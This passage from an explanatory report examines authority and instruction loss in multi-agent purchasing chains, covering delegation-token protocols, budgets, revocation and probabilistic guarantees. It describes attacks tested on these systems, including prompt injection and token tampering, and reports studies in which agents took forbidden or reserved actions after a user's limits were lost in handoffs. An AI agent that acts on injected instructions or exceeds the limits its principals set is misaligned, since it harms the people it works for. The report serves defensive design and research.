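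Prakash also made 100 attempts at each of six attacks: using a tool outside the scope, delegating beyond the maximum depth, reusing an expired token, signing with the wrong key, leaving the reason blank and tampering with the token. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks. The verifier follows fixed rules, so repeating an attack 100 times reveals little more than trying it once. The two attacks that ordinary tokens missed, excessive depth and a blank reason, break rules that only this protocol has. A dishonest agent can also satisfy the rule against blank reasons by giving a false one.

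SentinelAgent, which Patil (2026) describes in *SentinelAgent*, is for chains that involve US federal agencies, and it centralises the signing. Agents can't issue tokens themselves. An agent that wants to delegate asks a program called the Delegation Authority Service, which runs its checks and signs the next token. Patil's delegation calculus defines a token as a record of the sender, the receiver, a scope σ, the intended task, a set of policy rules π, the parent's hash, an expiry time and the service's signature. A chain is a sequence that starts with a person and in which each receiver is the next sender. Seven properties must hold along it:

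| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | Each scope is a subset of the one before: σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ |
| Intent preservation | No sub-task contradicts the person's original request |
| Policy preservation | Every rule that applied at the start still applies: π₀ ⊆ πᵢ |
| Reconstructibility | An auditor can follow the hashes from any action back to the person |
| Cascade containment | After a violation, there is a bound on further unauthorised actions |
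| Scope-action conformance | The agent makes only the software calls that its scope maps to |
| Output conformance | The agent returns only the permitted types of output |

An agent can't pass on more permissions than it was given, and it can add rules but not remove them. Software can check six of the properties exactly, but checking intent requires a judgement about language. SentinelAgent first looks for alarming words, then uses a small language model to judge whether the sub-task contradicts the original request. A final check overrides the model if the wording looks like routine work.

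Training on 190 examples from government work raised the share of malicious sub-tasks the small model caught from 1.7 to 88.3 per cent. In Patil's tests, the intent check caught 13 per cent of attacks reworded to sound harmless. On a benchmark of 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests, the full system caught every attack and blocked no legitimate requests, but the last two properties in the table achieved the same result without the intent check. Patil built both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges designing each attack so that one of the properties could catch it. A model checker, which explores every state a design can reach, also found no violations of the six exact properties in 2.7 million states. This tests only the design, so the prototype could still contain mistakes.

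All three companies in the purchasing chain would have to trust one signing service. Patil concedes that every guarantee fails if someone compromises that service. The prototype also signs with a shared secret, so its tokens, like macaroons, aren't safe for another company to check.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools. Every tool call needs its own short-lived token from a policy engine outside the model. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The child token must have the same action and resource as the parent, a call budget no larger, an expiry no later, and a smaller remaining delegation depth. Because the action and resource must stay the same, the gateway doesn't have to decide whether one is narrower than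 another. The drawback is that an agent allowed to make payments can't delegate permission to pay only carriers.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on public benchmarks for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap reduced the attacks' success rate from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o. It also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack, by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o. Those results mostly concern single tool calls. Delegation was tested in smaller scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. The paper leaves delegation between separately administered agents, as in the purchasing chain, to future work.

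| Design | Who signs a hop | Who can check the chain | What a budget limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol | The delegator | Any service, with public keys | The declared ceiling of one token |
| Patil's SentinelAgent | A central service | The central service | No budget among the seven properties |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap | The delegator, after a policy engine signs the first token | A gateway that tracks current state | The number of calls |
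| Asor's draft | Open after the first token | Any service, with public keys | Any quantity with a maximum, one token at a time |

### Where the standards stand

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service along a chain trace authority back to the person who granted it. Two IETF drafts have since tried to fill the gap. In June, Liu and colleagues, of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposed a "delegation_chain" claim to accompany "act". It holds one record per hop, with the delegator, the delegate, the time and the authorisation server's signature. Before issuing a token, the server must check that the new scope is a subset of the old one. But the scope and the delegator's own signature are optional in each record. Without them, D has the server's signed record of who delegated to whom and when, but must again trust the server about the limits of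 each delegation.

Asor's draft, dated 27 August, requires every token to carry the limits and doesn't need an authorisation server at each hop. Asor's company, Attenu, has an interest in the approach and supplies a library that implements it. Both drafts are first versions of individual proposals, which the IETF describes as work in progress that may change or disappear at any time. The June draft expires on 8 December 2026 and the August draft on 28 February 2027, unless renewed. Asor hopes to merge the proposal with two similar drafts, so the final format is undecided.

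### Two tokens for 1,500 euros

Suppose the firm's next order is for safety boots. A holds a token for 2,000 euros and gives B one for 1,500. B doesn't know which of two buying agents, E and F, will find the right sizes in stock, so it gives each a token for 1,500 euros. Every hop passes the subset check, because no token is for more than the one it came from. E and F each find the boots and pay 1,500 euros. Together they spend 3,000 euros, which is twice B's limit and 1,000 more than A's.

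The subset check works for permissions that aren't used up by using them. If B may read three files and gives E and F access to some of them, E and F together can't read anything beyond those three, because a union of subsets of a set is also a subset of it. The check isn't enough for spending limits because the amounts add up, as when B and C each stayed within the firm's limit on the helmet order but together exceeded it.

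B's own token also still works, as Asor notes of parent tokens in general, so B could spend another 1,500 euros itself. A depth limit doesn't help much, because it limits a chain's length but not the number of delegates per agent. If the chain may continue for three hops beyond B, and every agent issues two full-value tokens, there will be 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 tokens besides B's, and the fifteen together will allow 22,500 euros of spending. This total assumes that each token's value is spent only once. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the verifier doesn't track spending, and Prakash leaves totals to the software that runs the agents, so a token's value could be spent several times unless that software keeps count.

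One remedy is to split the budget. B gives E 900 euros and F 600, and keeps nothing for itself. In general, the delegates' ceilings plus whatever B may still spend must add up to at most B's own ceiling, which is the conservation rule from *Agent Contracts*. B's software has to record what it has given out, and it can reuse an unspent share only after that delegate's token has expired or been revoked. D can't check the split, because E's chain doesn't contain F's token. A split therefore depends on B's honesty and record-keeping, unless a trusted server issues all the tokens and checks the sum. Splitting also leaves money unused. If E finds the boots for 1,100 euros, it can't buy them, even though nobody has spent anything.

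The other remedy is a shared counter. E and F keep their tokens for 1,500 euros, but D maintains one balance for B's grant. D can do this because both chains contain B's token, which shows that the two requests draw on the same money. E's payment of 1,100 euros reduces the balance to 400, so D refuses F's request for 1,450. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, D could check two simultaneous requests against the same 1,500 euros.

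The counter also has to handle payments whose outcome is unknown. If E's request times out, the carrier or supplier may already have the money, so the reservation has to stay in place until D learns whether the payment went through. D can recognise a repeated request if its identifier stays the same across retries. But Zhou and Zhang point out that a language-model agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for example by splitting one purchase into two, and then the identifier no longer matches. The counter therefore needs to store the balance, open reservations, identifiers, known outcomes and the version of the grant that authorised each payment.

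This only works if every payment goes through the same counter. If F pays through a different service from E, both services have to contact one shared record before each payment. The chain then loses the main advantage of Asor's design, that a service can check it without contacting anyone else. Whoever runs the record also sees every purchase, and if the record goes down, all purchases stop. For the boots, the simplest solution is for the firm to put 1,500 euros in one account at D and allow no other source of payment, so that the account balance serves as the counter. If the firm can't restrict payments to one service, splitting the budget is more practical, but it requires trust in B.

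### Comparing scopes across companies

The subset check also requires a program that can tell which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy for two amounts in the same currency. But Otsuka and colleagues observe that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes across hops, so a service can't reliably reject a hop that widens the scope.

An example in Liu and colleagues' draft, included to show the format, also illustrates the difficulty. Agent A lets agent B carry out shopping-cart operations, and B lets agent C check the inventory for one item. A person would probably read the second permission as a small part of the first. But the written rules permit only "cart_op" at the first hop and only "inventory_check" at the second, so a program that compared them literally would conclude that C may do something B may not. The draft requires each policy to be at least as strict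 as the one before it, but lets implementers decide how to compare them.

Asor instead defines a small vocabulary of constraints. A constraint can set a maximum, list allowed or forbidden values, require a certain prefix or set a highest rank on an ordered scale. A verifier that encounters an unknown type of constraint must refuse the action. This prevents a misunderstanding from widening a grant, but purchases will fail whenever two companies use different terms. Errors are possible even with a shared format. For example, the compact form of the Agent Identity Protocol's token has a budget field in US dollars, while the firm pays in euros.

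Restrictions can also disappear before the chain begins. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail to anyone, so the mail service would also accept a message to Bob, even if it checks the credential properly. If the firm's rule that the customer list must go no further than B becomes a token for reading customer records, no later check can recover the limit on who may receive the list.

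### Withdrawing authority partway through a task

Suppose the firm cancels the boots at 2 pm and revokes B's token. In Asor's design, this also stops E and F, because a service must refuse a chain if any token in it has been revoked. But a service that checks offline uses a stored copy of the revocation list. If D refreshes its copy every ten minutes, it might still accept E's token until 2.10 pm. The Agent Identity Protocol mostly relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and its current code doesn't enforce revocation lists. If E's token expires at 2.30 pm, it could work until then. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk, but a task that takes days then needs repeated renewals.

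The alternative is to check at the moment of use. AgentCap's gateway checks every hop for revocation on each call. SentinelAgent varies the check by risk. A high-risk action, such as a financial transaction, needs fresh approval from the central service, so none can start after a revocation. Medium-risk tools check at intervals, and low-risk ones are audited afterwards. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) goes further and replaces the fixed token with a relation in an authorisation database. Each request triggers a new check that the delegation still exists and that its conditions, such as use only inside the company network, still hold. This suits one company with one database, but in the purchasing chain somebody would have to run a database that three companies trust and can reach.

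If chains branch and rejoin so that C receives authority from both B and another agent, should revoking B's grant stop C? Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that preserves access while at least one independent path remains valid. Liu and colleagues' draft covers only linear chains and leaves such cases to later extensions.

No method of revocation undoes actions already taken. Once E has submitted a payment, only D or the recipient can stop or refund it, and revoking E's token doesn't show whether the payment went through. If B has already sent the customer list to C, revoking B's access stops B from reading the list again but doesn't retrieve C's copy.

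### Authority that was properly granted

The customer list also shows how an agent can misuse valid authority. B's token allows it to read the list and to message C, so every signature and subset check still passes if B sends C the list. Prakash places such misuse outside the protocol's scope, along with collusion between agents that each stay within their grants. Asor argues that an attacker can't use prompt injection to make a delegate exercise authority its parent lacked. That is right if the checks work, but an attacker can still make the delegate use its own authority on the wrong target, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

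AgentCap reduces the risk by checking where sensitive values come from. For example, the agent can pay a payee the user named, but the gateway blocks the payment if the name appears only in a document the agent has read. Most of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o either aimed to make the agent write misleading text, which involves no tool call for the gateway to check, or exploited a value that the policy didn't protect or a data source that it didn't label as untrusted. In the purchasing chain, the firm would have to anticipate every value that needs protection before placing an order.

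SentinelAgent's output check covers the type of an answer but not its content, so a biased decision passes if decisions are a permitted type. Its intent check can't resolve an ambiguous request. Patil gives the example of a request to compile data on veterans for partner organisations, which could lead to community support or to a sale to insurers. Checking the wording can't settle which one the agent intends. A well-meaning delegate may also misunderstand the task, which is a separate problem.

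### What is transitive

"No wider than" is transitive, so if E's token is no wider than B's, and B's is no wider than A's, then E's is no wider than A's. D can rely on this without knowing anything about B's or E's models. The guarantee covers the permitted actions and targets, the ceiling on each token, the expiry time and the number of hops that remain. It holds only if the companies use terms in the same way, the signing keys are secure, and D carries out the checks. In practice, servers may skip such checks. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

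The relation limits each token separately, so it doesn't limit their total. A valid chain also doesn't establish that the grant is still in force, that the money is unspent, that a permitted action serves the firm's purpose or that anyone did the work. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the agent that did the work can add a final block with the cost and a hash of the result. The block's signature identifies the reporting agent, but the report is still that agent's own account unless the delegator or an outside party checks the result and signs too.

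## How do instructions and assumptions weaken from hop to hop?

The subset check protects limits written into a token, but most of what the firm wants reaches B as ordinary language. B then rewrites it for C and chooses what to keep, and signature checks don't compare the new wording with the old. The certificates that companies hold about each other can weaken too, even if nobody edits them, because models, prices and subcontractors change after the certificates are issued.

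### Limits that turn into advice

Say the firm tells A that nobody may order the helmets until the test report has arrived. A writes to B, "Test report still outstanding, please follow up," but leaves out that the order must wait for the report. B places the order and makes a note to ask for the report.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced this weakening in an experiment of 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In each run, one model call read the full policy and correctly spotted a missing approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third saw only the handoff and chose an action. When the handoff carried the original finding unchanged, no run ended in a forbidden action. When it left the approval for the next agent to sort out, 76.7 per cent of the handoffs no longer presented the approval as a condition, and 60.8 per cent of the runs ended in a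 forbidden action. The third call had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and its caveats as non-blocking, which probably raised the rate of forbidden actions. Across all types of handoff, that rate varied widely by model, from zero with GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both in thinking mode.

The firm's rule about the customer list limits how B may use a fact. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that summaries lose such limits more easily than the facts they govern. They scored how well each was preserved, from 0 (completely lost) to 1 (kept verbatim). When they capped the summary at 25 words, the score for limits fell from 0.95 to 0.69 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.92 to 0.56 with Qwen3-32B, while the score for facts stayed above 0.97 with both. A short message from B to C could therefore easily contain the helmet sizes, and even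 the customers' names, without the rule about who may see them.

Even when a limit survives a handoff, its wording affects how well it works. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a handoff containing a sensitive detail and asked it to write for an audience that shouldn't see that detail. With no limit attached, the detail leaked in 44 of 48 outputs, counting exact phrases and known aliases. Adding "use discretion" only reduced this to 35. "Please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6, and a plain statement that the detail was confidential reduced it to 2. So if B softens "must go no further than you" to "handle with discretion", the rule is nearly as weak as if B had left it out.

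Prohibitions may be especially vulnerable. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of single agents in long conversations. Mistral Large 3 obeyed its prohibitions 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it kept following instructions to include certain things in every reply. A required status line in one reply serves as an example for the next, but an obeyed prohibition leaves no visible example. Because the tests did not involve delegation between agents, they show only that each agent in a chain could have the same weakness.

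### Context that never reaches the delegate

Other information disappears because nobody thinks the delegate needs it. A knows that the building site accepts deliveries only before ten in the morning, but may not mention this when asking B to find a supplier, or B may leave it out when writing to C. C then books an afternoon delivery. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem from aviation and medicine, the authority gradient, where a senior person overestimates what a junior one knows and gives too vague an instruction. They expect capable delegating agents to make the same mistake.

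Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured this kind of loss in simulated checks of bank customers. They recorded when an agent discovered a fact that mattered to the bank's policy, then looked for that fact in every handoff on the way to the agent that had to act. Over two handoffs, Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 such facts in a fixed pipeline and 22 of 26 when a coordinating agent delegated to specialists. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18, respectively. A single agent lost none because it had no handoffs. The counts are small, both models are well behind the current frontier, and almost none of the runs handled the whole case correctly.

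Their test also shows that lost context can make agents too cautious. In one scenario, a customer's name matches an entry on a list of politically exposed people, but the date of birth and nationality don't. When the handoff omitted the mismatch, the deciding agent escalated a harmless case. In the purchasing chain, C might likewise refuse a legitimate address because A never passed on that the site had moved.

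### How deep the tested chains were

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) popularised the comparison with the children's game by passing text through repeated translations, and found that longer chains often distorted it more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes a fixed loss per hop and calculates the total loss as 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*, where ε is the share of the principal's intent lost at each of *k* hops. With ε at 3 per cent, five hops lose 14.1 per cent and ten lose 26.3 per cent. The 3 per cent is an assumed input to what the text calls a conceptual model, not a measurement, and the same caution applies to other single percentages quoted for loss per hop.

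The measurements don't fit a constant rate of loss per handoff. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 harmless office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it. Averaged over five models, agents took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks when working alone, 2.7 per cent with one level of supervising agents, and 19.8 per cent with three levels. With either one level or three, more than 70 per cent of the losses of the user's limit happened at the first handoff. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper hierarchies add more agents that can take a reserved action after the limit has been lost. Their deeper systems also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

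This is fairly good news for the firm, because the handoff from A to B is the only one it can inspect. If most of the loss happens there, comparing A's message with the original order would catch more than an equally careful check of a later handoff.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested the longest chains, with six hops. Each agent received a brief containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and passed it on in one of five formats. After six hops, a strong commercial model had kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format. It kept all of them when instructed to pass on every fact and repeat numbers and names verbatim. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61 and 82 per cent. But these agents mainly had to copy, whereas B has to turn an order for helmets into a request for transport. Zeng cites a study by Ao and colleagues in which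 accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages, and suggests that chains collapse when their stages transform the content or when the model is weak.

| Study | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One hop, with a smaller test of three | Limits survive worse than facts; over three hops the further loss is clear only when agents recall part of the previous handoff |
| Li and Wang | Two hops | 56 to 85 per cent of policy facts lost with a 32-billion-parameter model, 3 to 6 per cent with gpt-4.1-mini |
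| Xu and colleagues | One to three levels of supervisors | Reserved actions in 2.7 to 19.8 per cent of tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Up to four hops, simulated within one model response | Forbidden actions in 54.2 per cent of runs after two simulated hops and 79.2 per cent after four |
| Zeng | Six hops | At least 97.3 per cent of facts kept by a strong model, 61 to 82 per cent by a weak one |

Sun and colleagues also wrote more pressure to deliver into their longer chains, so the number of hops alone doesn't explain the increase. All five teams built their own synthetic tasks and ran every agent themselves. None tested a chain across companies, where nobody controls all the prompts.

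### Certificates used outside their scope or after their time

Certificates have a similar problem when people apply them to untested conditions. Suppose C's company tested its freight agent with a strong model in every role, then moved routine booking to a cheaper model. The Agent Card needn't change, and B would see no difference.

Xu and colleagues ran almost exactly this comparison. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's limit in 44.7 per cent of runs, more than any other single-model team, but took reserved actions in only 0.6 per cent of tasks. The model mostly avoided those actions even when the limit was lost. When the researchers kept Sol as the lead and used GPT-5.4 Nano for the work, reserved actions rose to 12.5 per cent. In supervised hierarchies alone, the figures were 1.0 and 24.9 per cent. An accurate certificate for the all-Sol team would have been of very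 little use in predicting how the mixed team behaved.

The task mix can change as well. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, borrow the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is certified to work. Outside those conditions, the guarantees that depend on them lapse, however capable the system is. Their proposed architecture therefore checks the domain before the agent acts and can restrict what the agent may do. If C's company tested deliveries to mainland depots, software can reject an order for an island, and it can also check the model version. But no simple test can establish that a new order is "similar to" the tested ones, which a certificate based on past runs often requires.

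Evidence can also expire. The supplier's quote lasts fourteen days, the carrier confirmed its tariff this morning, and the laboratory tested helmets from last year's batch. A certificate that relies on all of these is valid only until the first of them expires. If the tariff can change daily, a check on Monday doesn't support a booking on Wednesday. Each hop that waits for another lengthens the delay between check and booking. The tariff can be checked again at the moment of booking, but the helmets can't be retested that quickly.

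Finally, C's company might pass the booking to a fourth agent, G, adding a hop that C's certificate never covered. The guarantee still holds as a legal promise if C's company promised to answer for its subcontractors, but if it rested on tests of C's behaviour, it doesn't extend to G, which hasn't had those tests. A depth limit in C's token can prevent G from getting payment authority, but C can still send G the delivery details in an ordinary message.

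### The zone of indifference

An agent further down the chain often won't notice that something has gone wrong and ask about it. Tomašev and colleagues explain this using an idea from the study of human organisations. People who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking critically. For current AI systems, they argue, safety training and system instructions set the edges of this zone, and a model complies with any request that doesn't trigger a hard violation.

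The firm might need the helmets for a crew that starts work on 3 March. A asks B for seventy helmets at the best price, B asks C for the cheapest transport, and C books a slow service that delivers on 10 March. Each agent does what the last one asked, and no safety filter would object to any of the requests. But the helmets arrive a week late, because each agent acts as what Tomašev and colleagues call "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Tomašev and colleagues add that a longer chain gives small mismatches more room to spread.

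Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction": an agent should recognise when a request is acceptable on its face but ambiguous in context, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person. They argue for this without an experiment, but Sun and colleagues have some evidence that friction can work. They reused a set of damaged handoffs that had led to forbidden actions in 85.2 per cent of runs. When they gave these to the same models with an added prompt to check for authorisation, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

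However, that prompt told the models what to check. Nobody told C to check for a delivery date, and the date never reached it, so nothing in its instructions looked ambiguous. C could ask "by when?" as a routine question, but routine questions catch only omissions that somebody has anticipated. SentinelAgent's intent check, which compares a sub-task with the original request, would help only if C's side could see that request.

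Friction also has drawbacks. Each question delays the order while it goes back to someone who knows the answer, and B may guess instead of asking A. Tomašev and colleagues also expect delegates to be reluctant to challenge requests, because models tend to flatter and to follow instructions. A company that sells a freight agent also has a reason to keep it agreeable, since customers may prefer one that books without asking.

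### Errors that later agents catch or pass on

Errors along a chain don't always spoil the final result, so a correct result is weak evidence that the steps behind it were sound. MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) is a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, such as faulty specifications and lost context, based on records of whole runs. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,048 of those records and 780 more for smaller errors that didn't by themselves decide the outcome. It found at least one in 54.3 per cent of successful runs and 75.2 per cent of failed ones.

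Huang and colleagues then classified what happened to each error. Of the 1,930 non-trivial errors, the agent that made the error corrected or worked around 1,054. A coordinating agent stepped in on 298, and another agent repaired 42. The remaining 536 went uncorrected into later work. So when an agent didn't deal with its own error, the others caught it about 39 per cent of the time. Each run took place inside a single system whose agents could often see each other's work. In the purchasing chain, C can't see B's dealings with the supplier, so it would probably catch fewer errors.

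A language model labelled the errors. Two people reviewed 73 of its labels, and 64 were kept by both. They also found 21 errors that the model had missed, so the counts are probably too low. Most of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o.

Whether an uncorrected error matters depends on the task. Huang and colleagues rewound failed runs to an error, corrected the faulty step and let the agents continue. Because a failed run sometimes succeeds on a second attempt, they also rewound and continued runs without a correction for comparison. In four of seven set-ups, all multiple-choice or mathematics tests, continuing with a correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than continuing without one. Corrections made no clear difference on web-browsing and general assistant tasks, which are closer to buying helmets.

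Errors can also pass along a chain without growing. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the six-hop relay. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, but the neighbouring facts were not detectably affected. A wrong parcel weight in the purchasing chain is worse, because C uses it to calculate a price and B uses that price to calculate a total.

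### Preserve or justify

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, propose a rule to prevent silent changes. Whenever a request passes from one component to the next, each security-relevant field must either stay the same or change in a way that an independent check can justify. They extend the assumption-guarantee pair to include the fields a component must preserve and the transformations it may make.

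In one example, a payment is addressed to "merchant 9". Software on the way to the bank replaces this alias with an account number and signs the result. If that software is compromised, the account may belong to an attacker, but the signature will still be valid because the software did produce the message. The rule allows the payment only with a separate signed statement from a trusted directory that this alias corresponds to this account, for this task and until a stated time. A final check then confirms that the policy is current, nobody has revoked the authority and nobody has used the permit before.

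Zheng and Yang tested a prototype on 2,560 simulated attacks, and none caused a harmful effect. Among the configurations that lacked some of the checks, the best allowed harm in 65.6 per cent of the attacks. The prototype also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person. Zheng and Yang founded the company that built the prototype, and they chose the 32 types of fault themselves. They don't present the results as an estimate of real-world attack rates.

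The rule would help the purchasing chain with several of the weaknesses above. If B's message to C omitted the delivery deadline from a field marked as preserved, the chain would stop. An expired quote would fail the final check. G couldn't process the booking unless the configuration listed it as an approved component. But the rule can't protect the deadline unless somebody first puts it into a field. Zheng and Yang say they don't try to show that a trusted user intended the right task or that a trusted source gave true information.

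Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured how much can go wrong at that first step. In their system, a model extracts each of the user's requirements as a verbatim quote and a rule that software can check. The software then signs the list and tests the final decision against it. With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the agents' decisions broke a requirement in 62.5 per cent of runs with free-text handoffs and 14.6 per cent of runs with the signed list. Most of the improvement came from the signed system refusing to decide, which it did in 39.6 per cent of runs. The share of correct decisions rose only from 37.5 to 43.8 per cent.

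When the team supplied a correct list, no decision broke a requirement, so the remaining violations came from extraction. An attacker who added one line to the request before extraction raised violations from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with gemma-4-12b, while every signature remained valid. These are small models, and better ones would presumably extract more accurately, but preserving a record does not correct the errors already in it.

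Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a user's limits along a chain. In the first, each agent passed on a policy that the next could narrow but not widen. This eliminated reserved actions, but in the worst case it also blocked 54.5 per cent of the calls the task required, because agents couldn't predict what later ones would need and narrowed the policy too far. In the second, a separate component read the user's original request and checked every call against it. This blocked at most 3.5 per cent of required calls but let a few reserved actions through. For the firm, the equivalent would be a service that returns "allowed", "ask the buyer" or "refused" whenever C or D wants to act. The firm wouldn't have to show C and D the order, but the companies that run them would have to agree to use the service.

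### Contracts that bend

CONTINUITY refuses a request when a condition fails, and an ordinary conditional guarantee promises nothing in that case. For example, C's company promised freight at 300 euros or less if the weights were right to within 5 per cent, so it has promised nothing if they are off by 6 per cent. Under a robust contract, a small breach of the assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. If the input misses the assumption by a distance *d*, the result may miss the guarantee by at most *k* × *d*, where *k* is a number that the parties agree in advance.

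C's company could promise that freight will cost at most 300 euros, plus 3 euros for every percentage point of error in the weights beyond 5. If the weights are 11 per cent out, freight costs at most 318 euros. The helmets cost 1,680, so the total is at most 1,998, which is within the firm's ceiling. If the weights are 15 per cent out, freight could reach 330 and the total 2,010. The firm would then know that it might overspend by up to 10 euros, whereas the ordinary contract would set no limit on the overspend.

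These contracts combine easily, but their constants multiply. If the first hop can double an error and the second can triple it, together they can make it six times larger. Five hops that each double it can make it 32 times larger. Proportionality can also fail suddenly, as when a few extra kilograms move the shipment from parcels to a pallet and the price jumps. The contract therefore has to specify the range in which it holds.

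Measuring how much an instruction changes from hop to hop requires a distance between the original and its restatement. Weights, prices and dates have one, but instructions such as "must go no further than you" and "use discretion" don't. A usable distance would have to assign a number to any restatement, and a small number would have to guarantee a small change in what the next agent does. Similar wording doesn't guarantee that. An order for industrial helmets that meet the European standard EN 397 differs by only a few characters from an order for EN 812 bump caps, which aren't designed to protect against falling objects.

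Software can score how close two sentences are in topic, but the experiments suggest that this score doesn't predict behaviour. Wang and colleagues cut leaks from 35 in 48 to 6 in 48 by replacing one polite phrase with another, but replacing a plain statement of confidentiality with an order not to disclose made no difference. Sun and colleagues' score for damage to a handoff didn't predict harm either. Repeated compression weakened the condition in 97.2 per cent of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 31.9 per cent of runs. Leaving the approval to the next agent weakened the condition in only 76.7 per cent of handoffs, but led to forbidden actions in nearly twice as many runs. The models also reacted so differently that each would need its own *k*, measured again after every update.

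Bensalem and colleagues list graceful degradation of contracts under changing conditions as an open problem, and no published measure of meaning yet comes with the guarantee that a robust contract needs. For now, the companies can write robust contracts for weights and prices, but they have to treat any change of wording in the customer list as a breach unless someone has checked that the meaning is the same.

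## How much of a probabilistic guarantee is left after several hops?

A company that sells an agent can usually promise only a success rate, not that the agent will always do its job. If four parties in a chain each do their part correctly on 95 per cent of orders, the whole chain succeeds on between 80 and 95 per cent of them. The exact figure depends on whether the parties fail on the same orders or on different ones, which can't be worked out from the four rates alone.

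### The chain rule

The helmet order has four steps: A writes the request, B buys the helmets, C books the freight and D makes the payment. Say A gets 950 of 1,000 orders right, B gets 912 of those right, C gets 885 of those right, and D gets 880 of those right. The chain then succeeds on 88 per cent of orders. In symbols:

P(all succeed) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

The bar means "given that", so P(C | A, B) is C's success rate on orders that A and B have handled correctly. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly whether or not the parties' failures are related.

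To use the rule, somebody has to measure how well C performs on what B actually delivers. C's company usually has a different number, such as a score on test orders that its own staff wrote. Multiplying such scores requires assuming independence. The probabilistic version of *Agent Behavioral Contracts* assumes, as its fifth condition, that once a handoff is valid, the downstream agent's chance of keeping its contract doesn't depend on what happened upstream. The guarantee for two agents is then the product of their two success rates and the probability that the handoff is valid, so handoffs lower the guarantee just as agents do. Four agents have three handoffs between them, and if all seven probabilities are 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.70.

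An agent's test score can also overstate how well it does in the chain. Suppose C gets 95 per cent of its tidy test orders right but only 80 per cent of the orders that B has handled correctly, because B's messages are harder to follow. If B succeeds on 95 per cent of orders, both succeed on 76 per cent, whereas multiplying their 95 per cent scores would give about 90 per cent. The bounds below don't correct this error, because they all use success rates on the chain's own orders.

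### What separate success rates can establish

Even when the rates do come from the chain's own orders, they leave open how the failures overlap. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which Wassily Hoeffding and Maurice Fréchet published in 1940 and 1951, cover every possible overlap. For *m* parties with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of *p*₁ to *p*ₘ

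If four parties in a chain each succeed on 95 per cent of orders, each fails on 50 orders in 1,000. If no two of them ever fail on the same order, 200 orders fail and 800 succeed. If they all fail on the same 50, 950 succeed. If their failures are independent, about 815 succeed.

| Each party's success rate | Floor | Product, if independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.99 |
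| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.656 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

When the parties are very reliable, assuming independence makes little difference. A firm that wants a chain of four parties to succeed 95 per cent of the time needs 98.75 per cent from each if it assumes nothing, and 98.73 per cent if it assumes independence. With weaker parties, the floor soon becomes useless. If four parties each fail on 250 of 1,000 orders, their failures could together spoil all 1,000. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the floor for *m* parties is zero whenever their average success rate is at most 1 − 1/*m*. A chain of ten parties therefore needs an average above 90 per cent for the floor to be above zero.

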